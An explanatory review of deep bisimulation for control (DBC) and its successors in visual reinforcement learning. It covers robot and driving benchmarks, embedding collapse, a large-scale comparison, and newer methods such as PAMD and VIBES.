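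The proof shows that changing a variable that is not an ancestor of the reward leaves the distance at zero, which is the invariance DBC is designed to learn. It also shows that changing an ancestor can make the distance positive, but this is not enough to guarantee transfer to new rewards that depend on a subset of the same ancestors. Suppose the reward is x1 + x2 and both variables stay constant. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) always earn the same reward, so their distance is zero and they share a code. If the new reward is x1 alone, the first state earns 1 and the second earns 0, but the code cannot distinguish them. Transfer is still plausible when tasks are closely related.

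### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC in 2020 and 2021 on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, including Cheetah Run, a walking robot and a finger that spins an object. They ran each task with three kinds of background: the plain original, coloured circles that drift like gas particles, and natural videos from Kinetics, a collection of clips of human activities. They trained each method with 10 random seeds and compared DBC with SLAC, DeepMDP and two variants of DBC, one that replaced the encoder loss with a reconstruction loss and one that used a contrastive loss instead. The variants are the most informative comparison because they share the rest of DBC's architecture.

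SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds, which fits the argument for image modelling. With circles in the background, DBC's performance held steady while the other methods began to decline. With video backgrounds, DBC did substantially better than the rest, though the tasks became much harder for every method. On Cheetah Run, the scale of the published learning curves reaches 900 for plain backgrounds but 300 for video.

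To see what the encoder had learned, Zhang and colleagues plotted its codes on a plane, with similar codes close together. Neighbouring points came from images of the robot in similar poses against very different backgrounds. When they averaged the images behind 10 neighbouring points, the robot stayed sharp and the background blurred. An encoder trained by reconstruction placed these neighbouring images far apart.

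They also compared DBC with an encoder based on Castro's method, which uses an extra network to compute the distance between two codes. On the walking task with video backgrounds, DBC learned faster, though Castro's version did surprisingly well given that he had not designed it for control.

Two further experiments tested transfer. In the first, the researchers trained a walking agent with circles in the background, then tested it with video in the background without further training. They concluded that the encoder had learned to ignore the background whatever it contained. Transfer to a new kind of background is stronger evidence of invariance than good performance on familiar videos, which an agent might achieve by learning to handle only those videos.

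In the second, they froze an encoder trained on walking and used SAC to learn standing and running from its codes. For comparison, they trained SAC directly on images and on codes from a frozen DeepMDP encoder. They report that the walking code was enough for the new tasks. Walking, standing and running involve the same body and much the same variables, so this is a mild test of transfer.

### The driving test

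The most realistic experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent had to get as far as possible along a figure-of-eight highway in 1,000 time steps, or 50 seconds, among 20 other vehicles. Five cameras on the roof gave it a 300-degree view. The reward was the distance covered along the road, minus penalties for collisions and steering. Zhang and colleagues left out SLAC, which had proved easy to distract, and added plain SAC. The reconstruction and contrastive variants did poorly. The other three methods compare as follows after 100,000 training steps, averaged over 100 episodes:

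| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance | 123 m | 107 m | 179 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

DBC's final reward was 46.8 per cent higher than that of SAC, the next best method. Its lead in distance is much larger than the reported standard errors. Its lead in successes is less certain, because seven percentage points over 100 episodes is little more than one standard error. With only three random seeds, it is also hard to estimate how much the outcome varies between training runs.

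DeepMDP had the lowest crash intensity, but it also drove the shortest distance. Per metre driven, DBC's crash intensity was slightly lower, at about 15 against DeepMDP's 18. If a success means driving at least 100 metres, three quarters of DBC's episodes fell short, so the successful ones must have averaged more than 400 metres to bring its overall average to 179. The experiment supports the claim that DBC's codes were more useful than the alternatives of the time after short training, though none of these agents could drive reliably.

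Zhang and colleagues name several limitations of their work. They did not address tasks in which a short stack of images fails to reveal the full state, which might require an agent with memory. The agent also doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, though doing so could help it detect conditions unlike those in training. They left open whether L1 or L2 distances work better and whether Gaussian predictions are the right choice. DBC uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder, but the model could also help the agent plan. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) follows that last suggestion, using an on-policy bisimulation loss to learn codes for planning. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses a weakness that Zhang and colleagues don't list, DBC's dependence on frequent rewards, by replacing recorded reward differences with predicted ones.

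## How the bisimulation method fared in later analyses and tests

DBC learns its distances from differences in reward, so it has little to learn from when rewards are rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong analysed this weakness in a NeurIPS 2021 paper and found that the distances between codes can grow without limit or shrink to zero during training.

### Exploding and collapsing codes

Under a true bisimulation metric, the distance between two states is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, where c_R is the weight on reward differences and c_T is the weight on the future. DBC uses c_R = 1 and c_T = 0.99, so the maximum distance is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

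Nothing in DBC enforces this limit. Its target distances depend on the dynamics model's predictions of the next codes. If the model predicts codes that are further apart than any the encoder produces, the encoder spreads its codes to match. The model then learns from these codes and may predict codes that are even further apart. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding explosion and observed it in a version of CartPole. To prevent it, they shorten any code or predicted code that is longer than half the maximum distance (50 in this example), so that no two codes can be more than 100 apart.

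The opposite failure, embedding collapse, follows from a tighter limit on the on-policy metric. The largest distance between any two states is at most c_R/(1 − c_T) times the largest difference in their expected rewards under the current policy. If the agent has earned the same reward everywhere, this limit is zero and all states should get the same code. A dishwashing robot that is rewarded only for finishing a stack of plates, and has never finished one, would learn the same code for the sink and the doorway. It would then act the same way in both places, making it even less likely to find the reward that would separate them. The exact metric avoids this problem because it also compares actions that the current policy never takes.

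Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add two training signals to prevent collapse. One is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the agent's dynamics model predicted badly, so rewards vary even before the agent reaches its goal. The other is an inverse dynamics loss, which trains a network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive codes. The network can't do this if all codes are the same, but the loss doesn't push the encoder to store a background that the agent can't influence.

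They tested these changes on a CartPole task that rewards the agent only when the pole is within 1 per cent of the usual range of angles. DBC struggled, while plain SAC solved the task. Limiting the length of the codes was enough to make DBC perform as well as SAC. When the observations also contained random numbers, SAC failed too, but combining the length limit with intrinsic rewards still worked.

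On two image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the modified method beat DBC with and without video backgrounds. DBC was designed for settings with distractors, but it made no progress on the task that combined rare rewards with video. SAC, which has no bisimulation loss, did learn that task, though later than the modified method.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* prevents collapse by sampling predicted rewards from a distribution with a set minimum spread. Two predictions therefore almost always differ, which keeps the distance above zero. In simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards, the method reached success rates of 87.9 per cent at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4 per cent at pushing an object back. Part of this success comes from a separate exploration bonus. The random differences also separate two images of the same state as readily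 as images of different states, so they don't help the encoder learn which differences matter.

### A large-scale comparison

Researchers usually combine a metric loss with several other training signals and report only the final reward, which makes it hard to tell what the metric contributes. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, set out to separate these effects. Their co-authors include Doina Precup, who also co-authored the 2020 paper. They compared SAC and DeepMDP with five metric methods:

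- DBC;
- DBC-normed, which adds the limit on code length but not the intrinsic reward or inverse dynamics loss;
- MICo, which compares randomly paired next states instead of finding the cheapest shipping plan between two distributions;
- SimSR, which also uses random pairs but measures distance by the angle between two codes;
- RAP, which corrects reward differences for randomness.

RAP corrects for DBC's use of single recorded rewards, which can make identical states look different. If two identical states each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, the average squared difference between their recorded rewards is 0.5. RAP subtracts the variance of each state's reward, 0.25 for each, leaving the correct value, zero.

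Luo and colleagues used 20 tasks in which the agent receives measurements and 14 in which it receives images, all from the DeepMind Control Suite. Varying the kind and strength of distractor produced 370 configurations in total. They ran each configuration with 12 random seeds if it used measurements and 5 if it used images.

They also introduced the denoising factor, a score for how well an encoder ignores distractors. For each observation, they generate others that show the same task state with different distractors, and call the average distance between their codes Pos. The average distance between the codes of two observations picked at random is Neg. The score is

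(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

If Neg is 1.0 and Pos is 0.25, the denoising factor is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A perfect encoder scores 1 because changing the distractors does not move its codes. An encoder scores 0 if a new background moves the code as far as switching to a random observation does.

DBC consistently performed worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, did well on both measurements and images. In 2021, Manan Tomar, Amy Zhang (DBC's first author) and colleagues had found that a simple method similar to DeepMDP beat DBC on six image tasks with distractors.

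The comparison also casts doubt on greyscale video backgrounds, the test that most studies of metric learning use. These backgrounds were barely harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a clean background, and SAC lost little reward when the test videos differed from the training videos. Random noise in every background pixel was the hardest of the image settings. The greyscale results conflict with the 2021 paper, in which DBC did substantially better than DeepMDP and the other methods on video backgrounds. Luo and colleagues note that earlier evaluations had reported inconsistent results for the same algorithms.

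A simple change to the network often mattered more than the choice of metric. Layer normalization shifts and rescales the numbers in a code so that their average and spread stay under control. The encoders for images already included it, but most of those for measurements did not. Adding it changed the average reward, out of a possible 1,000, as follows:

| Task | DBC | DeepMDP | SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|
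| Walker run | 23.9 → 342.9 | 347.8 → 776.0 | 760.6 → 761.6 |
| Quadruped run | 219.5 → 291.3 | 381.1 → 891.1 | 847.4 → 832.9 |
| Finger turn, hard | 97.9 → 95.9 | 168.3 → 925.8 | 885.4 → 917.1 |

Layer normalization helped SimSR little because SimSR already fixes the length of its codes. DeepMDP, which doesn't use a metric, performed about as well as SimSR with layer normalization added. DBC improved greatly on one of these tasks but remained far behind.

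These scores still mix the metric's effect with the effects of the other losses. The denoising factor also depends on which states the agent visits, so comparing agents with different policies can be misleading. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second, isolated encoder that the agent did not use. They updated this encoder using only the loss under study, and a SAC agent collected the data for every method.

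Encoders trained only on a metric loss learned to ignore some distractors, but those trained only on self-prediction generally did better. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor. This is the most direct evidence against DBC's central idea, since DBC already includes self-prediction and its metric loss is supposed to provide the invariance. The isolated test covered only six tasks, all with measurements instead of images, so a metric loss may still help more with complex visual distractors.

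The study is also limited to simulated control, mostly locomotion, with SAC as the underlying algorithm. It reuses settings that earlier researchers had tuned for images, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage when the inputs were measurements. DBC's poor results may partly reflect its implementation. The released code replaces the absolute reward differences in the published formula with the Huber distance, which halves the square of any difference below 1. A reward difference of 0.3 therefore adds 0.045 to the target instead of 0.3.

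### Why the on-policy metric can react to distractors

In an appendix, Luo and colleagues describe a theoretical problem that better code would not fix. The exact metric gives two observations a distance of zero if they differ only in distractors. The on-policy metric does this only if the policy ignores the distractors, which even an optimal policy need not do.

Suppose a dishwashing robot can wash a pan now for a reward of 1, or fill the sink for no reward and earn about 1.11 at the next step. No further reward follows. With γ = 0.9, both choices are worth 1, so an optimal policy may wash the pan when the wallpaper is green and fill the sink when it is white. The on-policy metric then compares washing with filling, even though only the wallpaper differs between the two situations. The immediate rewards differ by 1 and the next states are 1.11 apart, so the distance is 1 + 0.9 × 1.11, or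 about 2. The exact metric compares washing with washing and filling with filling, and gives a distance of zero.

This undermines the causal claim in the 2021 paper. Irrelevant variables leave the distance at zero under the exact metric, but DBC trains on the on-policy version. For that version, the argument depends on the assumption that the policy already ignores the distractors. DBC's policy receives only the encoder's codes, so it can react to the wallpaper as long as the codes include it, and training on the metric then favors keeping it there.

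The counterexample with an optimal policy requires two equally good actions with different immediate rewards. SAC makes such cases less likely at the end of training because it also rewards the agent for acting randomly. An ideal SAC policy would split its choices between the two actions in the same proportions regardless of the wallpaper. Earlier in training, however, the policy is far from ideal and may depend on distractors.

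### Attempts to improve the metric

The same study contains evidence in favour of metric methods. SimSR earned the highest rewards on most tasks with measurements, and RAP on most tasks with images. But when Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR, its performance dropped sharply. RAP's lead is also hard to attribute to its metric, because its distance formula combines the lengths of two codes with the angle between them, and the published settings give the angle a weight of only one millionth. Luo and colleagues note that this almost disables metric learning. RAP also trains models to predict rewards and next codes, which may account for much of its success.

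Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a separate group at the Beijing Institute of Technology, changed the definition of the metric in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider two states in which the policy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, but through different actions. The average reward is 0.5 in both states, so the on-policy metric can give a distance of zero between them. The revised metric compares every possible pair of rewards and averages the differences, which gives 0.5. It also uses learned weights for immediate rewards and the future, instead of weights fixed in advance.

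MICo and SimSR were added to DrQ-v2, an algorithm that trains on altered copies of its images, and tested on nine image tasks. The original versions of both did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven tasks. With the revised metric, MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight tasks and SimSR on all nine. On Reacher Hard, MICo's score rose from 307 to 963 and SimSR's from 95 to 857, while DrQ-v2 alone scored 572. These gains are large but come from only three random seeds.

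However, the tests used the standard tasks without added distractors, so a better score does not show that the encoder has become better at ignoring irrelevant details. The new definition may weaken invariance. Comparing one of the example states with itself also gives an average reward difference of 0.5, so two images of that state with different wallpaper would no longer have a distance of zero. RAP is designed to remove this effect of randomness, whereas the revised metric keeps it to distinguish more states.

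Another option is to change how the encoder measures distance between codes. DBC uses a fixed formula, which may not suit the distances it has to reproduce. A network free to assign any distance to any pair of codes could match the targets by itself and leave the encoder almost untrained. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, propose a compromise:

δ(z, z′) = √[(z − z′)ᵀ G(z, z′) (z − z′)]

Here a small network outputs the matrix G for each pair of codes. G can weight some directions of difference more than others, but the distance must still depend on the difference between the codes. A constraint on G's overall size stops the network from inflating the distances. Roh and colleagues report that using this distance instead substantially improved several recent bisimulation methods on image-based control tasks.

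Other researchers separate relevant from irrelevant features without a metric. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, split each code into content and style, much as neural MISA uses two codes. They alter the appearance of an image and require its content code to stay the same. They combine that content code with the original style code to reconstruct the encoder's full output for the original image. Because content can include irrelevant details such as the robot's shadow, they also train the content code to predict the next content code. The method achieved state-of-the-art results in unseen visual settings on the DeepMind Control Suite and robot manipulation tasks. Unlike DBC, it requires researchers to choose image alterations that leave the task unchanged.

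### Learning bisimulation relations without a metric

Roberto Calandra, a co-author of DBC, later worked on the same problem with a different group. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that distance metrics are brittle and sensitive to their settings. Their method, VIBES, aims to learn which situations are equivalent without measuring how far apart non-equivalent situations are.

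VIBES builds on Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on sequences that model generates. Dreamer normally trains its encoder by reconstructing images. VIBES instead trains the encoder to produce a code that predicts the reward and, together with the action, predicts the next code. A second network predicts the next code from the full history of observations and actions. If this network does better, the code may be missing information that matters for what follows, and training pushes the encoder to include it.

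Freed and colleagues prove that if perfect prediction is possible, the best solutions group histories according to a bisimulation relation. This does not guarantee that the encoder drops distractors, because an encoder that keeps everything also meets the conditions. The pressure to discard information comes from limiting the code's capacity, which the encoder does by giving every code the same length and then adding a small amount of noise. Their theory does not cover the effect of this limit, so the evidence for invariance is experimental.

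The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, which adds background videos, camera movements and changes in the robot's colour to standard tasks. The scores below are average rewards after 500,000 steps, measured with background videos that the agents had not seen in training. HRSSM is another bisimulation-based method, and CoRe is a contrastive one.

| Method | Mean of six tasks | Reacher Easy | Walker Walk |
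|---|---|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 | 930 | 574 |
| VIBES without the rival network | 606 | 925 | 556 |
| HRSSM | 599 | 598 | 611 |
| CoRe | 586 | 340 | 744 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction | 417 | 360 | 639 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 | 332 | 547 |
| DBC | 68 | 89 | 29 |

VIBES had the highest mean score overall and the highest score on four of the six tasks. DBC had the lowest mean of all the methods tested, in a harder setting than in its original tests. HRSSM, which is also based on bisimulation, scored much higher, so DBC's failure does not extend to every such method.

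Without the rival network, VIBES still had a higher mean than every competing method. This reduced version predicts rewards and its own next code, as DeepMDP does, but limits the code's capacity. The result fits the finding of Luo and colleagues that self-prediction and normalization account for much of the performance of successful metric methods. Reconstruction improved VIBES's score on Walker Walk, so it was not always harmful.

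The second test, Realistic ManiSkill, places a robot arm in front of real indoor scenes. VIBES scored 562 at lifting a cube and 757 at turning a tap, against 284 and 278 for HRSSM. The larger version of DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, but the differences from VIBES were not statistically significant. VIBES used 3.3 million learned parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 10.5 million.

Freed and colleagues also checked whether images with similar codes shared a background. In the cube task, 8 per cent of an image's nearest neighbours under VIBES came from the same indoor scene, compared with 41 per cent under DreamerV3 and about 1 per cent expected by chance. VIBES filtered out the background much better, but DreamerV3 performed at least as well. A large enough model can apparently store an irrelevant background and still act well, at least when the background stays still.

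Discarding information also has drawbacks. VIBES learns what is relevant to one reward function, and Freed and colleagues warn that it must learn a new representation when the reward changes. This is more cautious than the 2021 paper's claim that codes transfer between tasks with shared causes. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong raise the related safety concern that an agent may discard information that seems unrelated to its task and then make unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations. For example, a driving agent trained only on empty motorways would have no reward-based reason to represent pedestrians.
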